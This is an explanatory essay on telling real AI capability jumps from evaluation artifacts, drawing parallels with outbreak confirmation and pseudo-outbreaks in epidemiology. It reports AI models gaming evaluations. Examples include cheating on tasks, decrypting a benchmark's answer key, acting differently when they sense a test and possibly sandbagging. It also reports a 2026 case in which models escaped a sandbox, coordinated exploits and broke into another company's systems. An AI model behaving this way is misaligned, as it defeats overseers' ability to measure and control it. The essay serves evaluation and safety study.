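# How to check whether an unexpected AI capability is real before treating it as a safety incident

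## What counts as a capability anomaly, and the ways to misread one

A capability anomaly is a result on an AI evaluation that is well above what evaluators expected. Evaluators usually have some idea of what score to expect, based on earlier models and the trend across them. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The companies that build the most advanced models run evaluations during training and before release, and government institutes and independent research groups run their own. Many test ordinary work, such as repairing software. Others test for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding the production of a pathogen. Several developers have promised to add safeguards once a model reaches a given level of such an ability, called a capability threshold.

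A model may score unexpectedly high because it has gained a dangerous ability sooner than anyone planned for. It may also have seen the answers before, the scoring program may have a bug, or a few attempts may have gone unusually well. Somebody has to decide whether to restrict the model, often before all the checks are in, and that decision depends on what caused the score.

### From a task to a score

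METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a procedure that is a good example to follow from start to finish. METR is a nonprofit that measures how much work AI models can do on their own. It starts with more than a hundred self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a success criterion that a program can check. For most of them, METR pays skilled people to do the same task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length.

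The harness is the software that gives the model its tasks and tools and records what it does. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides it into an agent harness, or scaffold, which lets the model call tools and act step by step, and an evaluation harness, which hands out the tasks and collects the results. METR chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures on a small development set of tasks, then measures the model on a separate, larger set. Choosing the scaffold and fixing these failures are part of elicitation, which is the use of prompts, tools, computing power and training to bring out what a model can do.

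The model attempts each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs, each with a limit on time and on tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). Every run produces a transcript, the full record of the model's reasoning, actions and outputs. A scorer, which can be a program, another model or a person, decides whether the attempt succeeded. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual reading to look for cheating in the transcripts, and several human reviewers then settle the score of each suspect run. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. The model's 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p*(*t*) = 0.5, where *p*(*t*) is the fitted chance of success on a task that takes a human expert *t* hours. The process takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the infrastructure breaks and runs have to start again.

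A reported score therefore depends on the model, harness and scorer together. In an example from Anthropic's guide, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. A researcher then found that the scorer rejected "96.12" where the answer key had "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that other tasks had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%.

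Even with a perfect scorer, the reported success rate depends on how evaluators combine attempts. If an agent succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task, the chance that three independent attempts all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Either figure may be the right one to report, since an attacker who can try again needs only one success and a customer wants every attempt to work. But an evaluator who reports the first figure one year and the second the next will show a rise from 42% to 98% even if the model hasn't changed.

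Even a correctly computed score is not the same as an ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers often report benchmark results as if the two were synonymous. A test has construct validity, a term from psychology, when it measures what it is supposed to measure. A measurement artifact is a result that comes from the test or its conditions rather than from the ability being tested.

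### The expectation can be the thing that is wrong

A result is anomalous only relative to an expected trend, and people tend to examine the result but not the trend. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counted from late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two further models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially outperformed both trends. Task length would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. A sixfold gain after a year would therefore look alarming against the first estimate but almost exactly on schedule against the second.

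AISI tested whether its February trend depended on any one model and found that leaving out a single model moved the doubling time only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The next two models still broke the trend, and when AISI published its results it could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. A stable fit to past models offers little protection against a change in how models are produced. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure, so expectations about those abilities deserve less trust than they once did.

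An expectation can also rest on an old test that was too weak. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations establish lower bounds on ability but never upper bounds, because better elicitation may always bring out more. In one example it cites, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a common type of memory error) in a benchmark. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts. Anyone who took 5% as the model's true level would have looked for a fault in the second test, even though it was the first that had understated the model's ability.

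Even a model's name can mislead, because it can refer to more than one version. AISI received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, and it did better than the version AISI had already reported on. Expectations based on the earlier version were therefore out of date.

Evaluators can at least stop their expectations from drifting after they see the result. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governmental members, describes preregistration as best practice, in which evaluators document and approve their experiments, and even draft reports of results, before they start work with the model. If they also write down the score they expect and why, anyone who later disputes whether the result is surprising can compare it with that record.

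### Four readings of a surprising score

If a score is far above a reasonable expectation, the ability may be real. The best support for that reading is a similar result on a different kind of test. Mythos Preview showed a jump on both AISI's short cybersecurity tasks and its cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to attack over many steps. The newer checkpoint completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. A bug in the scorer for the short tasks would not explain the range results. However, the ranges had no active defenders, and AISI says its results do not show how the ability would carry over to defended systems.

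At the other extreme, the ability is absent and the score is an artifact. Anthropic's guide describes several misconfigured METR tasks that asked agents to optimise to a stated score but gave credit only for exceeding it, so models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them. Comparing their scores would have suggested a difference in skill that did not exist. Contamination, the exposure of a model to test questions or answers, can also produce such an artifact. It may happen in training or during the run itself. For example, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the file history left by earlier attempts.

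People easily forget that an ability can be real even when the test mismeasures its size. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the newest models can do. Without the limit, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The test also has too few hard problems. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes twelve, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. A model whose reliability collapses on fifteen-hour tasks could get the same result as one that can complete hundred-hour tasks. METR similarly warns that its own measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In cases like these, the ability is real, but the number attached to it deserves little confidence.

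The fourth reading is that the model cheated, or reward hacked, meaning that it got a task scored as solved by a route the task's designers did not intend. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it measured a time horizon of about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, which is METR's usual rule, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, according to the trade publication R&D World, which also quotes METR's judgement that none of the figures is a robust measurement.

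A score obtained by cheating is still worth examining. It is invalid for the ability the test was meant to measure, but the cheating itself may take considerable skill. The OECD monitoring entry *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) reports that the model recognised a web-research test called BrowseComp and decrypted its answer key. That is poor evidence of skill at web research but rather good evidence of other abilities. A score can also overstate what a model did. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found models that earned credit for exploiting a particular software flaw when they had only crashed the server with a generic denial-of-service attack, which is much cruder.

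How often the fourth reading applies varies from model to model. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested on the same harness, and thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects the rate. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat. A low average rate cannot establish what happened in a particular run. More than one reading can also apply to the same result. For example, a model can solve half the tasks honestly and cheat on the rest, and the scorer can be faulty too.

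### False alarms, misses and escalation

A false alarm occurs when people believe a model has a dangerous ability that it lacks. A miss occurs when people fail to recognise a real dangerous ability, or recognise it too late to act. GPT-5.6 Sol could easily have caused a false alarm, because someone who saw only the 270-hour figure might have concluded that AI research was about to run without people. METR, which had the transcripts, concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work and could not fully automate AI research.

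The clearest recent case of a missed anomaly is at OpenAI. On July 21, 2026, the company disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a timeline according to which there were signs weeks earlier. Models in training had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI noticed when this caused an outage, patched the immediate weaknesses and resumed training. Within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the break-in. On this account, OpenAI found the fault in its test setup but missed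 what the models' use of that fault revealed about them.

Escalation means passing a finding to people who can restrict the model, warn others or notify authorities. It has many steps, which start when an evaluator shows a colleague an odd transcript. The two of them tell whoever runs the evaluation, who tells the managers with power to delay a release or limit access inside the company. The finding can then go to outside evaluators, other developers, the owners of any affected systems, and finally a government. The early steps take an hour of someone's time and are easy to take back. Notifying a government takes more work and is hard to undo, so it makes sense to ask for more evidence at the later steps. While the checks go on, people can also take a provisional measure, meaning an easy and reversible precaution such as cutting a test environment's internet connection.

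### Three things that people call an incident

Much confusion about when to escalate comes from the word "incident", which people use for a dangerous ability, for harmful conduct and for actual harm. The CSIS article offers a useful test for the first, which is whether the ability materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Whether the ability to write a good laboratory protocol meets that test depends on who has the protocol and what else they lack. Conduct has to be judged separately, because an obedient model can be dangerous in the hands of a malicious user, while a disobedient one may be too weak to hurt anybody. The Hugging Face case is memorable because it involved all three, but that also makes it a bad template for the ordinary anomaly, where there is only a score so far.

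Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm and uses "AI hazard" for events that plausibly could, so the OECD's monitor filed the BrowseComp case as a hazard. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count events that did or could have caused harm, which includes near misses. California's law on advanced AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require harm. The fourth is a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

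A high score on a test of a dangerous ability fits none of California's four kinds of safety incident, but it can still be the most important thing a developer learns that month. The exclusion covers only tests designed to bring out deception, so on a plain reading it would not cover a model that deceived its developer during a test of something else.

### Why compare this with an outbreak of disease

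Epidemiologists have long faced a similar problem. When a laboratory reports a cluster of positive results, they must find out whether people are really ill or whether a contaminated sample, a new test or a change in reporting has produced a pseudo-outbreak, an apparent cluster with no disease behind it. They have worked out an order for their checks, and they often take precautions before the checks are complete. The same approach can be used for AI, but repeating a surprising evaluation may be a less reliable check than taking a second culture from the same patient, which is fairly reliable, because a model can recognise a test and behave differently. According to the international network's guidance, a model's behaviour may shift when something in the input suggests an evaluation, and a model may notice that it is being tested without ever mentioning it. Barnett and Thiergart raise the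 possibility that a model might deliberately underperform to hide what it can do. If the score falls back to normal on a second run, the first result could have been a fluke, or the model could have held back on the second.

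## How epidemiologists confirm an outbreak

An outbreak, like a capability anomaly, can only be identified by comparison with what was expected. *Lesson 6*, a training text from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, defines an outbreak as more cases of a disease than expected in a given area or group over a given period. A cluster is a group of cases close together in place and time, whether or not there are more than expected. For example, four adults with cancer in one neighbourhood are a cluster, but a population of that size may produce four cancers without any common cause. Much of the early work in an investigation is finding out whether a cluster is an outbreak.

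The CDC says outbreak investigations should be "quick and clean" and lists thirteen steps, from preparing for field work to communicating the findings. Investigators find out whether an outbreak is real mostly through two early steps, verifying the diagnosis and establishing that an outbreak exists.

### Verifying the diagnosis

Investigators first make sure that the patients have the reported disease, because control measures often depend on the disease and a laboratory error could account for the whole increase. They compare the laboratory results with the patients' symptoms. If the two don't fit, as when a laboratory finds a dangerous bacterium in people who feel well, CDC advises asking a qualified laboratory scientist to review how the laboratory did its tests.

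Investigators also visit patients, and bring a clinician if they lack the training to judge the illness themselves. Patients can answer questions that a laboratory form doesn't cover, such as what they were exposed to, what they think made them ill and whether they know anyone else with the same illness. Investigators then count how many patients had each symptom and check that the pattern fits the diagnosis. Outbreak reports often present this count in their first table because it matters so much to the credibility of the diagnosis.

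All this is easier if the original material still exists. In *Healthcare Settings*, a chapter of CDC's field manual, Christensen and Fagan tell investigators to have the laboratory save every isolate (a sample of the microbe grown from a patient) that might be related to the outbreak. The Council to Improve Foodborne Outbreak Response explains in its 2020 guidelines, *Cluster and Outbreak Investigation*, that newer rapid tests have made isolates scarcer because they skip the growing stage. These tests give results sooner and may increase the number of reported cases, but they leave no isolate for DNA sequencing unless someone makes a follow-up culture. A laboratory that switches to such a test may therefore see more cases but have fewer isolates for checking whether the increase is real.

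### Comparing observed with expected cases

The expected number of cases usually comes from the health department's own records for the past few weeks or months, or for the same period in earlier years. For diseases that doctors don't have to report, investigators can use hospital discharge records, death statistics or national rates, or phone local doctors to ask whether they are seeing more cases than usual. In one CDC exercise, a county has twelve new cases of tuberculosis and twelve of West Nile virus in August, and students have to say what else they would need to know. Twelve cases could be routine for one disease and alarming for the other, depending on how many the county had in previous Augusts.

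Even a clear excess of reported cases may not be an outbreak. A new infection control nurse may report cases that a predecessor did not. A health department may have broadened its case definition, or a laboratory may have started using a more sensitive test. News coverage may have led patients and doctors to look for the disease. The population may also have grown, as it does in a college town at the start of term, which adds cases even if each person's risk stays the same. CDC lists all of these, along with misdiagnosis and laboratory error, as reasons reports can rise when the disease has not become more common.

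Most of these changes can be dated, so investigators can check whether the rise began at the same time as one of them. But matching dates don't prove that the change caused the rise, because a real outbreak can start in the same week that a laboratory changes its test.

Health departments sometimes investigate a single case, without waiting for more cases than expected, if the illness is severe, could spread or is one they know how to control. CDC's *Defining Field Epidemiology* notes that one case of a rare disease can be the first sign of a wider threat. Comparing case counts with expected numbers is most useful for common diseases, where some cases are always present and only the number is surprising.

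### Why either step can come first

CDC's texts give these steps in different orders. In *Lesson 6*, investigators establish that an outbreak exists and then verify the diagnosis. Christensen and Fagan put the diagnosis first, and so does the field manual's general sequence, as summarised in *Ten Steps of a Field Investigation*. CDC calls the order "highly variable" and says investigators often take both steps at the same time.

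Investigators can start by confirming the diagnosis or by checking whether there are more cases than expected, because each step can expose an error that would undermine the other. They can't look up the expected number of cases until they know which disease to look up, and even if every diagnosis is correct, there may be no more patients than usual. Where they start depends largely on how they heard of the problem. If a laboratory network notices several infections with the same strain, investigators already know the microbe and have to find out what connects the patients. If a caller reports that a dozen guests fell ill after a wedding, the connection is obvious but the microbe is unknown. Doing only the step that the first report made easy would be a mistake.

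### Suspected, probable and confirmed cases

To count cases, investigators need a case definition, a standard set of criteria for deciding who has the condition. It usually combines symptoms or test results with limits of time, place and person. CDC warns against including the suspected cause in the definition. If investigators think the west wing of a building is making people ill, they should count illness anywhere in the building and then compare the wings. If they count only illness in the west wing, every case will seem to support their theory. AI evaluators could make the same mistake by looking for odd behaviour only in runs where they already suspect a leaked answer.

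Investigators are often unsure of a diagnosis in the first days, so they grade their cases. The Pan American Health Organization's definition of meningococcal disease, which CDC reproduces, has three grades:

- A suspected case has a sudden fever and at least one further sign, such as a stiff neck or altered consciousness.
- A probable case is a suspected case in which the patient's spinal fluid is cloudy, or in which there is an ongoing epidemic and a link to a confirmed case.
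- A confirmed case is a suspected or probable case with laboratory confirmation, which means a positive culture or the detection of the bacterium's antigen in the spinal fluid.

These grades let a health department report "nine suspected, two confirmed" on the first day and revise the figures as results come in. Readers can see how much evidence supports each number, and the department doesn't have to choose between announcing an outbreak and keeping quiet. Some cases stay probable for good, for example because a doctor decides that the confirming test is too expensive or unnecessary. When diarrhoea breaks out on a cruise ship, American investigators typically test a few passengers and, if all of them have norovirus, presume that others with similar symptoms have it too. Some other countries count only people who test positive themselves, so their totals for the same ship would be lower.

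The strictness of a case definition should depend on its purpose. Early on, investigators often use a loose definition that includes possible cases, because they want to see the full extent of the problem and may not get a second chance to collect the data. When they later test a theory about the cause, they tighten the definition, since including people without the disease would make the comparison less clear. With AIDS and SARS, which were new diseases, officials instead began with narrow definitions so that the patients they studied almost certainly had the disease. They could broaden the definitions once they had a laboratory test.

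Changing a case definition can also change which patients are counted, even if the total stays the same. In 1989, doctors encountered a new syndrome that combined severe muscle pain with a high count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. Officials first required at least 2,000 eosinophils per cubic millimetre and no other known cause. They later lowered the threshold to 1,000 but added a requirement of muscle pain bad enough to interfere with daily life. In CDC's exercise on this episode, four of seven patients meet each definition, but the revised one drops a patient with a count of 2,064 and milder pain and adds one with a count of 1,670 and disabling pain.

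### Acting before confirmation

CDC lists control measures eleventh among the steps of an outbreak investigation, but the list follows the logic of an investigation rather than its timing. If officials know of a suitable measure and have it available, CDC advises starting it "even before" the investigation. For example, one child with measles in a community where other children are susceptible can justify a vaccination campaign before officials know how the child caught it.

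Measles is an easy case because doctors already know how it spreads and have a vaccine. When the source of an outbreak is unknown, officials may not know what to close or recall until they investigate. They don't always need a laboratory to find the source. In Louisiana in 1990, investigators of an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, a form of pneumonia, compared 27 patients with 54 people who had not had the disease. Twenty-five of the patients had shopped at a particular grocery store, compared with 28 of the others. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of having shopped there in the two groups, was (25 × 26) ÷ (28 × 2), or about 11.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 78.7. Further questions led investigators to suspect a machine that sprayed mist over the vegetables, and the laboratory then found the outbreak strain in its water.

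Williams, Whitlock and Wise, in *Acute Enteric Disease Outbreaks*, describe a working rule for deciding what caused an outbreak. Investigators usually want clear and convincing evidence of two of three types: the pattern of illness, the tracing of a product through its supply chain, and laboratory tests. Sometimes they cannot get laboratory evidence because the suspect lettuce or milk has been eaten or thrown away. A negative test doesn't clear a food either, since the contamination may have been in a portion that nobody tested. CDC's *Multistate Foodborne Outbreaks* says that officials can sometimes act on other strong evidence without waiting for a laboratory to find the microbe in the food.

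Early action can be disruptive. A recall of onions, for example, can lead to recalls of every pizza and salad made with them. Officials can start with a milder measure, such as advising people to cook the food thoroughly, and CDC expects them to change, narrow or expand their measures as they learn more.

### Time limits on checking

Careful investigators can always think of another test to run. The main international safeguard against endless checking is the *International Health Regulations (2005)*, the rules under which countries report health threats to the World Health Organization (WHO). The current text, which dates from September 2025 according to WHO, requires each country to be able to assess every report of an urgent event within 48 hours. If the assessment shows that the event may be an emergency of international concern, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. WHO should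 therefore learn of such an event no more than about three days after the national authorities do.

Annex 2 of the regulations sets out how to make the assessment. A single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus or influenza of a new subtype goes straight to WHO. For other events, officials answer four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
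3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If two of the answers are yes, the country must notify WHO. None of the questions is about whether a laboratory has confirmed the cause. The annex gives an unknown agent as an example of an unusual event, so not knowing the cause counts in favour of reporting. Suppose several nurses at one hospital develop severe pneumonia and nobody knows why. Illness among health staff supports a yes to the first question, and the unknown cause supports a yes to the second, so the country may have to notify WHO before any test has come back positive.

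Under the regulations, countries that know too little to answer the questions should still keep WHO informed and consult it about what to do. In a negotiating draft of the Annex 2 flowchart, WHO told countries that reached the outcome "not notified at this stage" to reassess when more information became available. After notifying, a country has to keep sending case definitions, laboratory results and case numbers, so its first report need not be complete or even correct.

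WHO also picks up signals from other sources, and must ask the country concerned to verify them before acting on them. The country must reply or at least acknowledge the request within 24 hours, and share whatever information it has, even if it is still checking. WHO has published guidance to help officials apply Annex 2. According to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), it includes worked scenarios and case definitions for the four diseases that countries must always report. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Glossary 5C Health Emergency Simulation Exercise* records that WHO followed 273 events between January 2013 and February 2014 but listed only 56 on the information site it uses to alert governments.

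Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, officials notify WHO of a case of a listed disease within 24 hours of confirmation. Because the deadline starts at confirmation, it doesn't limit how long the checks can take. The protocol partly makes up for this by allowing officials to discuss a strongly suspected case with WHO while they wait for laboratory results, but it doesn't require them to.

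The 7-1-7 target gives a country seven days from the first case to detect an outbreak, one more day to notify public health authorities, and another seven to complete its early response (Global Health NOW, 2026). Laboratory confirmation is part of the response, so the country notifies the authorities before a laboratory has confirmed the outbreak. By 2024–25, more than 90 countries were using or piloting the target, according to Devpolicy's *Stronger outbreak responses in the Pacific start with locally embedded knowledge*.

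Countries still miss the full 7-1-7 target in most outbreaks. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights* (2026) compares 109 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable disease with 484 others. Countries met all three targets in 23% of the vaccine-preventable outbreaks and 40% of the rest, or about 37% overall. They detected 73% of the vaccine-preventable outbreaks on time and gave notice of 78% on time, but completed the early response on time in only 39%. The main delays were in starting the response and in laboratory confirmation. None of the polio outbreaks met the full target, probably in part because laboratories need several stages of processing to identify the strain. Countries volunteered these data, so the figures may not be typical. In Tanzania, the main problem was slow detection. AFENET's *Strengthening Outbreak Detection and Response in Tanzania* reports on-time notification for 85.7%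 of events and on-time response for 78.6%, but only 42.9% met all three targets.

### Counterparts in an AI evaluation

Most of these steps have a counterpart in checking a surprisingly high model score. Confirmation is the hardest to match, because no laboratory culture can show that a model has an ability. Evaluators have to decide for themselves, preferably before the test, what evidence they would need to call a finding suspected, probable or confirmed.

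| Outbreak investigation | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Check for laboratory error | Check the scorer and harness for faults |
| Visit patients | Read transcripts |
| Keep specimens and isolates | Save the transcripts, the exact model version and the test setup |
| Compare observed with expected cases | Compare the score with a forecast written before the test |
| Rule out changes in reporting, case definition, test method, awareness or population | Rule out changes in scoring rules, elicitation, number of attempts or choice of tasks |
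| Grade cases as suspected, probable or confirmed | Grade the finding in the same way |
| Begin control measures early | Take provisional measures, such as cutting internet access |
| Notify by a deadline, even if the cause is unknown | Escalate by a deadline, even if checks are unfinished |

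## False outbreaks and what exposed them

### Whooping cough in New Hampshire, 2006

In March 2006, a laboratory worker at Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire went to the staff clinic after three weeks of coughing fits and vomiting, and tested positive for pertussis (whooping cough). By early April, 15 more people in the same laboratory had a respiratory illness and a positive or equivocal test. The hospital suspected an outbreak and responded quickly and on a large scale. Months later, follow-up tests found almost no sign of pertussis. CDC's *Outbreaks of Respiratory Illness Mistakenly Attributed to Pertussis* describes this case and two similar ones.

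The hospital used a polymerase chain reaction (PCR) test, which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect. Its test looked for only one sequence, called IS481. According to CDC's *Best Practices for Use of Polymerase Chain Reaction for Diagnosing Pertussis*, this test is especially prone to false positives because the pertussis bacterium has many copies of the sequence. Some related bacteria have it too. No standard protocol existed at the time. Researchers had documented about 100 versions of the IS481 test, and few laboratories had established how accurate theirs was.

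The hospital counted staff as suspected cases if they had a positive or equivocal PCR result, whatever their symptoms, or if they had a cough with at least one classic symptom (coughing fits, a whoop when breathing in, or vomiting after a cough). In April it offered antibiotics and vaccination to everyone in its clinical laboratories, but 18 more suspected cases appeared in other departments, including some that treated patients. In May it began screening all staff for respiratory symptoms and testing anyone who had them. By June it had 134 suspected cases, 98 based on PCR results and 36 on symptoms alone.

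In *A rough, tough cough*, Kathryn Kirkland, who led the hospital's infection control team, explained the reasoning to Carter. Pertussis looks like a cold in its first week, which is also when people are most contagious, so once it is circulating, any respiratory symptom could be pertussis. This makes sense if pertussis is circulating, but if it isn't, the hospital is giving an error-prone test to everyone with a cold, and the more people it tests, the more false cases it will find.

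Three kinds of follow-up test pointed away from pertussis. The first was culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium. The hospital sent 192 specimens from staff with symptoms, including 27 of the suspected cases, and none grew the bacterium. Culture misses many real infections. CDC puts its sensitivity at 56% at best, and lower if the patient has already had antibiotics or the specimen was collected late. But even if culture detected only one infection in ten, the chance of missing all 27 infections would be 0.9²⁷, or about 6%.

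CDC then retested 111 of the hospital's original DNA extracts, looking for IS481 and a second target called ptxS1. One extract had both. Another 24 had only IS481, and CDC classed those as indeterminate. Finally, a laboratory at Vanderbilt University tested blood from 39 people with suspected cases who had not been vaccinated during the outbreak, looking for antibodies. One result was positive, one was intermediate and 37 were negative.

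The hospital's head of pathology, James AuBuchon, had a reasonable objection to the retest. He told Carter that the hospital's test targeted a sequence with 50 to 100 copies in each bacterium, IS481, while CDC's targeted one with a single copy, so the hospital could detect infections that CDC would miss. That could explain the 24 indeterminate extracts. But CDC also tested for IS481 and found it in only 25 of the 111, which the objection doesn't explain, and the objection doesn't apply to the blood tests. CDC concluded that pertussis was unlikely to have been the main cause of the illness, though a few cases may have been real. Nobody established what most of the sick staff had. Tests for viruses and other bacteria found only two specimens that might have contained a related species, *Bordetella holmesii*.

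By then the hospital had tested and treated 978 ill staff, 16% of its workforce, and kept them off work until their results came back negative. It had given preventive antibiotics to another 1,311 people who had been in contact with suspected cases, and vaccinated 4,524 staff in a one-week campaign. Its laboratory, which normally ran about 200 pertussis tests a year, ran 1,300 in a month and a half, and managers who feared running out of staff pleaded for faster results. The hospital also cancelled some elective procedures and closed beds, according to the trade article *Lessons from 'the pertussis epidemic that wasn't'*.

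The response also made it harder to find out whether the outbreak was real. Antibiotics make the bacterium harder to grow, and the blood study had to exclude anyone vaccinated during the outbreak, which included most of the staff by June. With little extra effort, the hospital could have preserved more evidence by taking blood and culture specimens from more of the early cases before treating them.

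The two other outbreaks in CDC's report each began with a child who seemed to have a real infection. In Massachusetts in 2006, a toddler in a children's hospital tested positive for both DNA targets. The hospital then found 507 staff with respiratory symptoms. Of these, 36 tested positive, but 33 of the 36 had no classic symptom. None of the 32 specimens cultured grew the bacterium, and all 23 blood tests were negative. The state laboratory was already using the better, two-target test, but it still counted a single target as a positive result, which made the second target of little use. Of the 33 specimens it called positive, 29 contained only IS481.

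In Tennessee in 2004, a laboratory grew the pertussis bacterium from a five-week-old baby, and health officials evaluated 1,459 people and offered them antibiotics. Of 317 people tested by PCR, 43 were positive, but only two of those had coughed for at least two weeks. No other culture grew the bacterium. However, four of the 11 PCR-positive people who had blood tests showed signs of recent infection, so some of these cases were probably real. CDC thinks the baby may have been an isolated case, but because that case was certain, it would have been easy to believe in an outbreak.

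### Errors in collecting specimens

It isn't clear where the New Hampshire results went wrong. In other false outbreaks, investigators have found where the error occurred, and it can happen before the specimen reaches a laboratory.

*Pseudo-Outbreak of Pertussis Attributable to False Positive PCR Results From Clinic Contamination* (2011) describes 125 cases reported between November 2008 and September 2009. Classic pertussis symptoms appeared in 98% of the early cases but only 63% of those after April. The later specimens also contained much less pertussis DNA. The test needed an average of 40.8 rounds of copying to detect it, up from 33.7. If each round doubles the DNA, a typical later specimen started with less than 1% as much as an earlier one.

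The share of pertussis tests that came back positive rose from 6% to 36%, which would normally suggest a worsening outbreak, but cultures and blood tests were negative. More testing alone can't explain the rise, since testing more people with mild symptoms usually lowers the share. Investigators tested the clinic that had seen most of the cases and found pertussis DNA at 61% of the sites they swabbed, from laptops to glove containers, according to Fox News' *CDC finds pseudo outbreak of whooping cough*. They suspected the DNA came from vaccines, some of which contain harmless traces of it. Staff could pick it up on their hands and transfer it to the swabs they used on patients. CDC now advises clinics to prepare vaccines well away from where they collect specimens.

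A contaminated product can cause the same error across a whole country. *Wickerhamomyces anomalus Pseudo-Outbreak Associated with Medical Lubricating Gel, South Africa, 2023–2024* (Maluleka, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes 426 patients with positive cultures for an unusual yeast in seven of South Africa's nine provinces. The investigators first checked whether the rise coincided with laboratories adopting a new identification machine, and it did not. Some patients had given blood samples through catheters that doctors had inserted using a supposedly sterile gel, so the investigators tested unopened sachets of the gel and found that all of them grew the yeast heavily.

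Doctors had accepted many of these results as real, judging the yeast clinically relevant in 28 of the 48 cases where their opinion was on record. At least ten patients received antifungal drugs. Regulators and the health department received a report of the outbreak on August 21, 2023, but the department did not tell hospitals to stop using the suspect batches until December 8. Cases fell sharply after a national recall.

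### Errors in the laboratory

*Pseudo-squared* (Hasegawa, Sekar and colleagues, 2025) describes how a University of Iowa hospital traced the cause of odd culture results that a doctor noticed in two patients with bone infections. Each patient already had a bacterium that explained the infection. Four days later, one of each patient's three surgical cultures also showed a different bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, but only one colony in the first case and two in the second. The hospital's incubation system automatically photographs every plate, and the photographs showed no *Pseudomonas* in the first 48 hours. Since this bacterium grows fast, it had probably reached the plates later. Laboratory records then showed that, immediately before handling both patients' plates, the technician had handled another plate covered in *Pseudomonas* on the same open bench.

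This evidence is circumstantial, and the investigators acknowledge that DNA sequencing could have strengthened it. But both patients recovered without long-term treatment for *Pseudomonas* and had no recurrence after six months. The photographs were especially useful because they showed when the bacterium appeared, which the final result could not show.

Laboratory errors can also be intermittent. At the Naval Medical Center in San Diego, a rare yeast appeared in tissue from four surgical patients over 24 days. Staff suspected contamination early and inspected the materials they used to process specimens, including a nutrient broth, but found nothing. Investigators returned to the broth after noticing that the yeast had grown only from tissue ground up in it, and never from blood or fluid that had not been through that step. Larson, Graf and colleagues (2026) report in *Pseudo-outbreak of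 Candida famata due to intermittent contamination* that the broth was the source. Only some tubes in the batch contained the yeast, so one clean inspection was weak evidence that the broth was uncontaminated. The yeast also settled at the bottom, where it was hard to see unless someone shook the tube.

### Errors in diagnosis

An apparent outbreak can also come from the person who classifies the cases. *Classification and rates of adverse events in a Malawi male circumcision program* (Kohler, Namate et al., 2016) reports an audit of the first 3,000 patient records at a clinic in Lilongwe. The audit found 418 possible complications, a rate of 13.9%, compared with 1.5% to 8% in clinical trials. Most were infections, which suggested a problem with the surgery.

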